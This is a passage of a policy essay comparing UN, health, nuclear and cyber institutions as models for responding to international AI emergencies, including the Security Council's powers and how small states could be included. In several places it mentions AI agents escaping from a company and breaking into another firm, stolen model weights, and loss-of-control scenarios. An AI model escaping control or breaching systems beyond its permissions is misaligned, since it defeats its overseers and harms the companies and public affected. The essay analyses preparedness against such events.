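A country can also suffer for reporting. On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant to the WHO. Two days later, on the day the WHO named it Omicron, Britain stopped flights from South Africa and five nearby countries, and the United States and the European Union announced similar restrictions. The WHO had advised against travel bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch health officials then found Omicron in samples they had taken before South Africa's report, so the variant had reached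 Europe before the bans began.

Every health ministry saw South Africa punished for its openness. One case does not prove that punishment stops countries from reporting, and South Africa went on sharing its data. But the health regulations offered it little protection. A state that significantly interferes with travel beyond what the WHO recommends must give its reasons within 48 hours, but it faces no penalty if the reasons are poor.

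The same problem could be worse for AI. If a government reported that a model had escaped from one of its companies, other governments might block that company's services at once. They might be right to, because a network block can work within minutes, while a travel ban is usually imposed after the virus has already spread. But the stronger the case for a block, the more a report would harm the company, and the company would know this before it reported the escape. States could reduce that harm by agreeing in advance that any block in response to a report must rest on stated evidence and expire unless they renew it.

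On 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden set off radiation alarms. The source was a reactor at Chernobyl that had exploded two days earlier, and the Soviet Union had told no other country. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and other states that may be affected "forthwith", and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. The country must then keep supplying information that could help others limit the harm.

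This duty applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and could matter for safety in another state. The convention sets no numerical threshold, and the country that had the accident decides whether the duty applies. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers identified the southern Urals as the most likely origin, but Russia denied responsibility and no state has acknowledged the release. Neighbouring countries can at least measure a radioactive cloud, whereas the theft of an AI model's weights may leave no evidence outside the company's own logs.

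The IAEA also has a seven-level scale for the severity of nuclear events. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says that standard vocabulary like this lets different organisations interpret an event quickly, without renegotiating what words mean during a crisis. But somebody still has to apply the scale to incomplete facts. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, raised the rating to 5 within a week, and raised it to 7, the maximum, only a month after the earthquake.

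Computer crime has its own contact networks. The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty of 2001 that many states outside Europe have joined, requires each party to keep a contact point open at all hours. Through these contact points, police can ask another country to preserve data before someone deletes it, give legal information or help locate a suspect. The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime provides for a similar network. Seventy-two states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that monitors the Council.

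In an AI emergency, a quick request to preserve data could save the logs of what a system did. But the networks exist to investigate crimes, and most computer crimes require intent. OpenAI says nobody intended its agents to break into Hugging Face. Police might open an investigation while the cause was unknown and then find no crime to investigate, even though the danger had not passed.

The UN's own directory of cyber contacts avoids this difficulty because it covers security incidents whether or not they are crimes. Security Council Report says that 121 states had named contacts by January 2026, which leaves 72 that had not. The directory is the closest existing thing to the network of contact points that Truby wants, and governments could extend it to AI by giving the same officials another task. However, it is voluntary, and governments that list a contact are not obliged to report anything.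 It also connects governments only with each other. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach and then wrote to a public inbox. A directory of this kind would have helped only if the company had first told the American government and American officials had passed the message on.

### Assisting

The negotiators who drafted the nuclear notification treaty in 1986 also wrote one on assistance. A country that needs help asks other countries directly or through the IAEA, and specifies what it needs. The countries it asks must promptly say whether they can help and on what terms. The requesting country directs the work on its own territory. The treaty also sets out how the parties handle costs and what legal protection foreign staff have if something goes wrong. Otherwise, lawyers might have to negotiate these terms during the emergency. The IAEA keeps a register of the teams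 and equipment that its members are prepared to send, but no member has to send them.

Customs officers or licensing rules used to keep relief workers from using the satellite phones and radios they brought with them. Under the Tampere Convention of 1998, a treaty on emergency telecommunications with about fifty parties, states agree to reduce these barriers during a disaster. The UN's emergency relief coordinator handles requests, with support from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The convention defines a disaster as a serious disruption of society caused by an accident, nature or human activity, so it would cover an AI emergency without amendment. It could also help with one of Truby's proposals, since a country whose networks had failed might need foreign radio equipment to send authenticated messages. As with nuclear assistance, the affected country must consent to any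 help.

The UN's wider system for humanitarian aid rests on a 1991 General Assembly resolution, which created the post of emergency relief coordinator. Since 2005 the system has divided the work into "clusters", each with an agency in charge. The World Food Programme, for example, leads the emergency telecommunications cluster. Everyone therefore knows before a disaster which agency will supply satellite links and which will run clinics.

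These agencies could do a lot about the consequences of an AI emergency. The ITU and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction have studied what happens when digital systems fail by accident, for instance after a solar storm or a heatwave. According to their report, summarised in UN News' *UN leads call to prepare 'for when digital systems fail'*, secondary effects account for up to 89 per cent of the disruption when a natural hazard affects digital services, and up to ten times as many people can suffer as were exposed at first. Kamal Kishore, who heads the disaster office, said, for example, that most telecom towers have about nine hours of backup power, and that when they shut down, cash machines stop working too.

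The study covers natural hazards and other accidental disruptions, and its figures may not carry over to an AI failure. But a telecom tower without electricity will run out of backup power just as quickly whatever caused the blackout. UN disaster assessment teams usually aim to reach a country within 12 to 48 hours of a request. By the time a team arrived, many of the towers could already be down. Most of the useful assistance would therefore have to be in place beforehand, in the form of spare generators, stored cash and staff who can run a hospital using paper records.

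The UN could do much less about the cause of an AI emergency. It has no team that could examine a frontier model and work out how to stop it, and the people who could do so mostly work for AI companies or a few national institutes. Chatham House recommends cross-border teams of technical experts for this purpose, but thinks it would be most feasible to start with allied countries whose AI safety institutes already trust one another. The UN could at best register such teams, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents, and pass requests to them.

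The UN may also struggle to get enough money and help from its member states. Its humanitarian appeals in 2025 raised only about a quarter of what they sought, and many rich states kept scarce vaccines for themselves during the COVID-19 pandemic. Engineers who understand a failing AI system would be even scarcer, and their own governments would probably want their help first.

### Ordering

Only the Security Council can give orders to every member state. Any member state or the Secretary-General can bring a danger to its attention. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council must first find that something threatens or has broken the peace, or that a state has committed aggression. It can then choose measures without armed force under Article 41 or, if those would be inadequate, military action under Article 42. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto.

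Article 39 does not define a threat to the peace. Security Council Report describes the decision that one exists as political rather than strictly legal, which gives the Council wide discretion. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although no state or armed group had caused it. On this precedent, the Council could treat a runaway AI system as a threat even if no one intended harm.

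The Ebola resolution is a weaker precedent for giving orders, because the Council used it mainly to urge states to send help and lift travel restrictions. The Council did less about COVID-19, using the milder wording that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace and security. It didn't adopt that resolution until July 2020, five months after the WHO's declaration, because the United States and China had been arguing over whether to mention the WHO. The same two countries would have to agree in an AI emergency.

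Article 41 lists measures that the Council may take, including the "complete or partial interruption" of postal, telegraphic, radio "and other means of communication". The Charter's drafters in 1945 were thinking of ways to isolate an aggressor, but Security Council Report notes that lawyers have cited these words as support for measures against digital networks. An order to block access to an AI service from abroad would plainly interrupt a means of communication, while an order to shut down a model inside a data centre would do so only if the phrase were stretched. The Council could still order a shutdown, because the list in Article 41 is not exhaustive. It is more doubtful that Article 42 allows the Council to authorise a forcible cyber operation, since that article refers to "air, sea, or land forces".

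The Council's legal power is therefore broad, but its decisions bind states, not companies, so the state where a company or its servers are located has to carry them out under its own law. Guterres told the Council on 24 November 2026 that the companies that build AI must also be held accountable, Xinhua reports, but the Charter gives the Council no direct way to hold them accountable.

A Security Council order to suspend a service in Virginia would be addressed to the United States, which could veto it. China could likewise veto an order to suspend a service in Shanghai. If either government agreed that the service had to stop, it could shut the service down without the Council. Council orders would be more useful in an emergency that had spread to other countries. If thieves had copied a dangerous model onto servers in thirty countries, some of them slow to act, and the United States and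 China both wanted the copies removed, the Council could require all thirty countries to find and disconnect them.

The Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw, and it imposed a trade embargo four days later. Agreement of that kind is now rare. AsiaOne's *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (2026) reports that Guterres considers the Council paralysed when it comes to ending conflicts. Members also disagree about whether AI is the Council's business. Russia has questioned how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate. At the end of 2025, France and three non-permanent members issued a statement on AI and international security that took no position on who should govern the technology. The Stimson Center attributes this caution to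 divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

Even a united Council would be poorly prepared. In September 2026, researchers at New York University examined its readiness in a paper with the subtitle "Aware but Unwired". The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* identifies five gaps:

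1. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on the risks of AI.
2. It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm that involves AI.
4. It has not worked out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
5. It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and the monitoring of sanctions.

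The paper is about armed conflict, and the second and fifth gaps would matter little in an AI emergency. The lack of expertise would matter most. The Council's fifteen ambassadors would have to judge a company's claim that its system was under control, and they would depend on the largest national delegations for advice. Establishing responsibility would be less of an obstacle, because the Council can find a threat to the peace without naming a culprit, as it did with Ebola, although it would still need to know which system to switch off.

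The paper's remedies are modest because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new Council body for AI. It recommends regular briefings, better use of existing expert groups and a clearer view of how AI relates to Article 39. Security Council Report similarly proposes an informal expert group on technology. The Council could clarify the Article 39 question before any emergency by stating that a severe loss of control over an AI system may threaten the peace. The statement would not bind the Council later, but it would leave members with one less point to argue about when an emergency began.

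### What the systems have in common

Mengesha finds that the health, nuclear and infrastructure systems, despite their many differences, share three features: an advance commitment to notify and coordinate, compatible procedures across organisations, and standing venues where people can reach a shared understanding of the situation and align their responses. These features are useful for assessing the UN's possible roles because an institution can have or lack each of them regardless of its formal powers.

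| Role | Commitment to notify | Compatible procedures | Standing venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | None | Proposed for the Emergency Platform, which states did not approve | None for crises; the Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets yearly |
| Coordinating information | Binding for disease and nuclear accidents, absent for AI | A four-question test for disease and a seven-level nuclear scale, but no UN scale for AI | The WHO and the IAEA; a cyber directory with contacts from 121 states |
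| Assisting | None; the affected state asks for help | Agreed terms for nuclear and telecommunications aid | The UN's humanitarian system, without AI specialists |
| Ordering | None | Charter rules on voting, but no criteria for AI | The Security Council, which can meet at any time |

The UN has plenty of venues for discussing an AI emergency, but what it lacks most is commitments from states to report one. More authority would not make up for this, because even the Security Council, which has the strongest powers of any UN body, can't use them against a danger that nobody has reported. The WHO can't order states to do anything, but it often learns of an outbreak within days because states have agreed to report outbreaks and it can question them when they don't. In an AI emergency, a duty to notify would probably help more than a new power to give orders.

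That duty would be harder to write for AI than for disease. Mengesha gives several reasons. AI harms do not fall into clear categories, since a cyberattack may turn into a failure of biological safety. Events may also move too fast for institutions to learn by trial and error, and the older systems had decades to build trust. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) also cautions about copying the auditing and monitoring of aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, because those arrangements deal with specific subjects while AI systems are decentralised. The locations of the world's few hundred nuclear power reactors are public, but nobody has a comparable list of the computers that can run a capable model.

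Mengesha proposes a way to start without waiting for a treaty. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a plan for each, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two plans that rely on the same engineers. Companies with good plans might gain easier access to public computing power or government contracts, and could forfeit a bond if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met. The proposal does not depend on the UN, though a UN office could keep a register of such plans for governments. Because the UN office would have no contracts to offer and no means of collecting a bond, states would have to provide the incentives.

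### A UN platform with authority of its own

Some proposals would go well beyond the existing treaties. The most ambitious is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, recommends a global platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, built on the UN's digital technology office and related bodies. The platform would coordinate, deliberate and set standards, with "necessary implementation and oversight authority". International conventions could gradually make its standards binding. The platform would also strengthen emergency response and the sharing of information about cross-border risks.

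The platform is attractive because one office could receive an alert, check it against its own knowledge of the system, ask member states for help and insist that they act. At present those tasks would be divided among a cyber directory, a humanitarian agency and the Security Council, none of which has a specific mandate for AI emergencies. The platform would also get its mandate from all 193 member states, rather than from the five that hold a veto.

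No state has agreed to it. An Assembly mandate could create the platform and pay for its staff, but it couldn't give the platform power to bind governments, because the Assembly doesn't have that power itself. The power would have to come from the conventions, which would bind only the states that joined them. The United States opposes much weaker arrangements. China supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance, but that doesn't mean it would accept a UN body's authority over Chinese laboratories. Guterres is still asking states to take the first step. In Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

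In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, suggest a way around the deadlock. They want an international AI agency that would begin with a coalition of willing states, because "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis". The agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build expertise. It would not license every model. Such an agency would be easier to start, but without the United States and China it would have no authority over most of the systems likely to cause an emergency.

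A disaster might change what governments will accept. Chatham House advises them to prepare draft agreements now, and cites an amendment to phase down a group of greenhouse gases, whose text was ready years before states adopted it in 2016. The nuclear treaties were adopted within five months of Chernobyl, but they required governments only to give notice of an accident and to answer requests for help. Forty years later, the IAEA still has no power to shut down a reactor.

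## Including states without advanced AI capacity

Rules on giving notice and answering requests for help matter most to countries that could do little about an AI emergency on their own. Truby treats their position as a reason to choose the UN. The argument rests on four premises:

1. States that build no frontier AI are still exposed to its failures.
2. Those affected by emergency decisions should have a say in them.
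3. Gaps in any one state's defences raise the risk for all.
4. Only a universal body will reach these states.

Without the claim about a universal body, the rest of this list gives good reason to want a wide coalition but no particular reason to want the UN.

### Exposure to foreign systems

The United States and China hold most of the world's capacity to build advanced AI. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and institutions elsewhere 13. Most UN members therefore depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

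Africa has especially little digital infrastructure. The Costa Rican co-chair of a session of the Geneva dialogue said that 5G networks covered 12 per cent of Africa's population in 2025, against 70 per cent in Asia and the Pacific, and that Africa attracted 3 per cent of the world's data-centre investment in 2024 (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*, transcript). iAfrica, citing a study by the UN Economic Commission for Africa, reports that the continent has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centres.

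Countries with few data centres still use AI in public services. Health workers in Rwanda, for example, have used an application that gives clinical support and translates to and from Kinyarwanda. The United Nations panel warns that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. A system could therefore pass its developer's tests and still fail in a Rwandan clinic.

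Countries that use little AI can still be harmed by an AI emergency, though they are less exposed to outages today than they will be in a few years. The panel finds that adoption in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, lags far behind, and that a quarter of the world's people are still offline. Low adoption gives some protection, since a market trader who takes cash can keep trading when a payment model fails. But a country's exposure also depends on how many of its services share one system and whether they have a fallback. If most people pay through a single mobile-money network, one fault can stop most payments. Some harms, such as an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, can also reach people who don't use AI at all.

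### A say for those affected

The moral claim that affected people should have a say is easier to defend in a narrow form: a state that can stop a service on which foreign hospitals rely should have to hear from those hospitals' governments. Those governments know things that the state doesn't, such as which wards use the service and how long they can manage without it. Taken literally, the broader claim would give every country a vote on every American export rule.

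In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, according to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models, and that Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. The company called the order a misunderstanding. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration the suspension caused in the cybersecurity and technology industries. The models were new, so few public services can have depended on them. Had the order covered a model that hospitals had used for two years, a US security measure would have caused outages in other countries.

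Every state could help write emergency rules in advance, although there would be no time for all of them to vote on each decision while a system is out of control. They could agree, for example, that anyone who suspends a service must exempt hospitals where possible, or give them a few hours' notice. The rules would also have to apply to companies. The private sector produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025, so executives who do not attend UN meetings make many of the decisions that affect small states.

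### Weak links

One country's weakness endangers other countries in some emergency tasks but hardly matters in others. Economists who study shared defences distinguish between tasks in which everyone must succeed, such as maintaining the sea wall around an island, and tasks in which one success is enough, such as finding a cure.

Removing copies of a stolen model is like maintaining the sea wall. In the earlier case of copies on servers in thirty countries, suppose twenty-five countries are certain to find and delete theirs, and the other five each have an even chance of doing so. If the five outcomes are independent, the probability that no copy survives is (1/2)^5, or about 3 per cent. Further spending in the twenty-five capable countries would not raise this figure.

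A single official who notices a new fault can warn every country. If each of twenty countries has an independent 10 per cent chance of spotting the fault on the first day, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. With five countries, it is about 41 per cent. Even countries with poor monitoring are therefore worth including, provided that somebody listens to their warnings.

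The difficulty with the premise is that the most dangerous systems are not in weak states. OpenAI's agents escaped from an American company, and two countries hold 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest clusters. Better security at a few laboratories would therefore probably reduce the risk more than incident teams in fifty small states. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the Geneva session that developers may move their activities to places with weaker oversight. That is plausible for companies that build applications, but a frontier developer needs a huge data centre and so has few places to go. The premise is strong for stolen models and models that anyone can download, but weak for an accident inside a leading laboratory.

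### Who has been left out

The usual evidence for a universal body is a count from 2024. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them and 118, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none. The Scientific Panel's July 2026 report gives the figure of 118 in the present tense, as the number of countries not engaged in major discussions of AI governance, and the Costa Rican co-chair repeated it in Geneva a few days later.

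It is out of date as a description of 2026. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German foundation FES, reports around 4,000 participants from more than 170 countries at the Geneva dialogue. Brookings reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July, and that Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI and semiconductors, had grown to 24 signatories in June. Even if no country had joined both, about 140 UN members had joined neither in their own right. Attending a two-day meeting is a much weaker connection than being party to an agreement, and none of these arrangements assigns anyone to answer an emergency call.

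The claim that only the UN can reach states without advanced AI capacity is hard to defend. A developer can reach all its customers at once, and regional organisations can reach most of their members. The UN's reach into AI may not last, since participants in a discussion organised by Brookings pointed out that the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session of the Dialogue. But states can take part in the UN without an invitation and without having to side with Washington or Beijing.

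Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, but can help other countries make their rules and safety standards compatible. Costa Rica has proposed a minimum to reach before the 2027 session, including shared terms, comparable risk classes and incident reports that countries' systems can exchange. A health ministry in Togo could then send an alert that officials in Vietnam could understand without calling to clarify.

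### What capacity means in an emergency

A country that cannot build a frontier model can still have much of what it needs in an emergency. Its capacity is easier to judge one task at a time.

| Task | What a small state can arrange itself | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Counts of failed payments, reports from hospitals, a contact point staffed at all hours | Warnings from the developer and from other countries |
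| Diagnosing | A record of what failed and when | The developer's logs, access to the model, specialists |
| Deciding | A named official with legal powers | An estimate of how long the fault will last |
| Containing | Disconnecting the service, switching to manual work | Repair or withdrawal of the model, removal of copies abroad |
| Informing the public | Radio, registered senders, messages in local languages | Confirmed facts about the cause |

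Small states depend on others most for diagnosis, but the Scientific Panel says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) is the most systematic attempt to list what governments need. It starts from the observation that governments usually prepare for the disaster they consider most likely, and often guess wrong. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. The researchers therefore look for capabilities that would be useful across many futures, without estimating how likely each future is.

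The method starts with four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber threats. The scenarios chosen within each class differ along three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether anyone intended the harm. A capability is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off the deployment of a model. For every pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater decides whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply its own priorities to the completed grid, for instance by looking only at capabilities that help in many scenarios and do little damage.

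The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities. The researchers rated these themselves, with at most two raters for each, and treat the results as tentative. They judged that all but one of the 13 would need advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable at the same time, so a government with "a partial set of capabilities may effectively hold nothing". Existing institutions could more easily handle biological and cyber scenarios.

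The ratings are for a generally competent government, so they probably understate the difficulty for a poor one. They also measure the capabilities needed in a crisis, not those any particular country has. Mengesha and colleagues leave the assessment of individual countries to later work, but note that cutting off computing power is easier in the country where the computers are.

If a response needs twelve capabilities at once, giving a small state three of them helps little unless other states can supply the rest. With prior agreement, one country could supply the diagnosis and another the legal order to a data centre, while the affected country disconnected its own services. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every set of priorities. Small states can do both fairly cheaply, starting by deciding which ministry is in charge.

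Coordination is useful almost everywhere, but it seldom ends the crisis. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability.

### A small state on a Friday evening

Suppose a country of three million people uses the same foreign model to screen mobile payments for fraud and, in hospitals, to translate patients' accounts of their symptoms and suggest whom to treat first. At six on a Friday evening, the developer installs a faulty update. The model starts rejecting legitimate payments and ranking urgent patients too low, but only in the national language and a few others that the developer rarely tests.

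The central bank notices within an hour, because the filter is now blocking 30 per cent of the country's million daily payments. The hospitals take longer to notice, because a wrongly ranked patient looks like any other patient in a waiting room. No one connects the two problems until a doctor phones the health ministry's emergency line and reaches an official who has heard about the payments.

Officials can now show that both faults began at about six, which points to the shared supplier. They cannot tell whether a bad update or an attack caused them, because the logs are abroad and the developer's local sales office is closed until Monday. If four other countries using the same model have reported similar faults to a common desk, a clerk with a list of the reports could connect them without knowing anything about AI, and the cause would be much clearer.

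The decision on payments is easy. Switching off the filter would release 300,000 legitimate payments, while the number of fraudulent payments getting through might rise from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day. The hospitals have a harder choice, because they can return to human triage only if they still have enough nurses and interpreters who know how to do it. Meanwhile, the government announces on the radio that people's money is safe, because a rush to withdraw cash could do more damage than the filter.

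By midnight the country has contained the harm at home without foreign engineers, although only the developer can fix the model for everyone else. Under the capacity condition, this is therefore an incident and not an AI emergency. The result would be different if the whole payment platform ran on the foreign company's servers and nobody in the country could bypass the filter, because every shop would then have to wait for someone abroad to respond. The most valuable help for this country would have been advice, a year earlier, to insist on a switch that it controlled.

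### A place in the scheme

The COVID-19 pandemic provides a serious objection to the inclusion argument, because poor countries had a place in the global vaccine scheme and still went without vaccines. That scheme, COVAX, was set up in June 2020 and bought vaccines for countries that could not bargain directly with manufacturers. According to *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines*, 92 poorer countries and territories qualified for doses for up to 20 per cent of their people, funded by governments, companies and philanthropists.

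By December 2021, low-income countries had received 73 million of the 9.72 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses administered worldwide, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. That was less than 1 per cent of the doses for about 8 per cent of the world's population. The main cause was that rich governments had made their own deals with manufacturers, which left COVAX short of supply. African countries had expected 66 million doses through COVAX in the first half of 2021 but received 18.2 million, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

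COVAX did help poorer countries. Itad, a consultancy that evaluated it, found that the scheme fell far short of its target of two billion doses in 2021 but delivered 833 million doses to low- and middle-income countries, close to the 950 million planned for them. Health Policy Watch reports that, according to modelling by Imperial College London, COVAX vaccines had averted 2.7 million deaths in the 92 countries by the end of 2022. COVAX distributed its doses reasonably well but had too few, because its richest members were competing with it for vaccines.

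An AI scheme that relied on scarce engineers could fail in the same way. Knowledge is easier to share, because a company that has found the fault in a model can send the repair to every country at almost no extra cost, whereas a dose can protect only one person. Both cases arose in April 2026, when restricted AI models began searching for software flaws. The Scientific Panel reports that developers gave access only to selected organisations. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, which made it safer for everyone who used it, but a finance ministry outside the selected group could not use the models to check its own payment software.

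A UN scheme should therefore concentrate on help that can be copied, such as warnings, diagnoses and repairs. For anything scarce, it would need firm commitments in advance, such as a fixed number of engineers' hours from each large developer. General promises of help did little for COVAX in early 2021 and would do little here.

### Direct help from capable states

If engineers and evidence are mostly in a few countries, those countries could help others directly. An American official can call an American developer, and a British or Japanese AI institute can lend specialists to a partner it already trusts. A UN office would add a step, because it would have to ask the same people for the same help. This objection to a UN role seems right for close allies of a capable state, which would be unwise to wait for the UN.

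The case for relying on an ally's help is much weaker for countries that have no capable ally, or whose ally is the source of the problem. In June 2026 the state best able to restore access to Anthropic's models was the one that had ordered the restriction. A helper may also expect something in return, such as a contract for its own companies or a vote at the next summit. A UN register of expert teams from several countries would reduce these problems, because a state could choose which team to admit to its networks, on terms that everyone had seen beforehand. The engineers would still come from the capable states.

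### The bargaining power of customers

States without frontier developers can also set conditions on the AI they import. *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, calls this "demand-side governance". Importing countries can require risk assessments, certificates or insurance for any system that operates in their markets, and can restrict purchases for public services to companies that comply. The report argues that states with large markets, digital infrastructure or public budgets have considerable leverage even if they build no frontier models.

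The June cut-off increased that leverage. American policy is to sell American AI to the world, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the order might discourage foreign governments from building their future on it. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, also saw other countries' wish for control over their own AI as an obstacle to American exports. Customers can threaten to switch to Chinese models whose weights are free to download. Switching would protect them against a sudden ban, because the producer cannot withdraw such a model, but they would lose the protection of a producer that can monitor how people use the model and intervene when they misuse it.

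The Mumbai report's examples are Brazil, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, none of which is both small and poor. A developer would hardly notice losing the three-million-person country in the example above. Such countries would have to negotiate together. A panel at an AI summit in India, summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, suggested that they pool their resources and use their combined market power, and pointed to the South-East Asian association ASEAN's AI Safety Network. According to FES, speakers at an event during the Geneva dialogue cited the treaty banning landmines as a case in which small and medium-sized states worked with campaigners to contain a severe danger. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

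Customers have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract and the least during an outage, when they need the supplier more than the supplier needs them. Before signing, a group of small states could negotiate for a few specific terms: a telephone number that someone answers at weekends, prompt notice of faults, access to the relevant logs, and the right to return to the previous version of a model. With those terms, the officials in the example would have had their diagnosis on Friday night. The UN could publish a template contract, but a regional purchasing group could also do this.

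### Priorities and money

Before the Geneva dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to make capacity-building their top priority, while most other groups chose safety. The submissions were not a representative survey, but the split is easy to understand. A minister whose country has no data centres and few AI specialists wants the means to use the technology, and may suspect that safety rules will mainly keep countries like theirs out.

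Building capacity and improving safety partly coincide in an emergency, because a trained response team does both. But much of what governments call capacity does not involve emergency response. A new data centre may help an economy grow without helping anyone notice that a hospital system has failed, and credits to use a foreign company's models could even increase a country's exposure. A commentary in Tech Policy Press makes the related criticism that the UN's vision for AI entrenches the concentration of power that the Scientific Panel warns about. An emergency programme would have to keep its budget separate, or the money would probably go to projects that bring ministers more publicity.

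The emergency part need not be expensive. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, or $250,000 a year if each is paid $50,000. Desks in all 118 countries from the 2024 count would cost about $30 million a year, and a shared team of fifty specialists at $500,000 each would add $25 million. These are rough guesses that leave out equipment and training, but even several times the $55 million total would be much less than the cost of a single large data centre.

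Someone would still have to pay every year, including years without an emergency. The UN's regular budget would be the steadiest source, but the United States is its largest contributor and opposes new UN structures for AI. Voluntary funds are easier to start, and the Scientific Panel mentions Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI, but such funds tend to run short, as the UN's humanitarian appeals did in 2025. The UN Economic Commission for Africa told finance ministers that "public budgets alone will not suffice" to close the continent's investment gap, and suggested pension funds and sovereign wealth funds among other sources. That may work for data centres, which can earn a return, but pension funds will not invest in night-shift staffing, which earns none.

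The remaining candidates are the AI companies, which profit from selling to these countries, employ most of the specialists, and would cause many of the emergencies through their mistakes. A small charge on their foreign sales could pay for the desks, and companies could cover part of the charge by contributing specialists' time. No UN body can impose such a charge, so customer countries would have to write it into their own laws or contracts. Companies would probably then raise their prices to recover some of the cost.

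## The case for the G7 and other small coalitions

A few governments have legal authority over most of the companies, engineers and data centres that matter in an AI emergency. Supporters of small coalitions conclude that those governments should run the response, because only they can stop a failing system at its source. They can also agree on a plan sooner than 193 states could, and share secrets with each other that none of them would give to the UN. Supporters add that the UN is slow, short of money and easy for one powerful member to block.

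The case rests on speed and capability, and does not require the G7 to have a better right to decide than anyone else. A country whose hospitals have lost a service gains more from a quick repair, even one it had no say in, than from helping to decide on one that comes too late. If coalitions really would be quicker and more capable, even states outside them should want them to exist.

### Control over the failing system

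In June 2026, a single order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to cut off every customer of its two newest models. No other government, and no UN body, could have required this.

American officials may also know the systems they are dealing with. Brookings reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before release. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

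All this is evidence of the capability of the United States more than of the G7 as a whole. The other six members have little of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, though Britain has a respected testing institute and France has a leading developer, Mistral. If an American model failed, the decisive order would come from the US government, whether or not the other six agreed.

### Speed and secrecy

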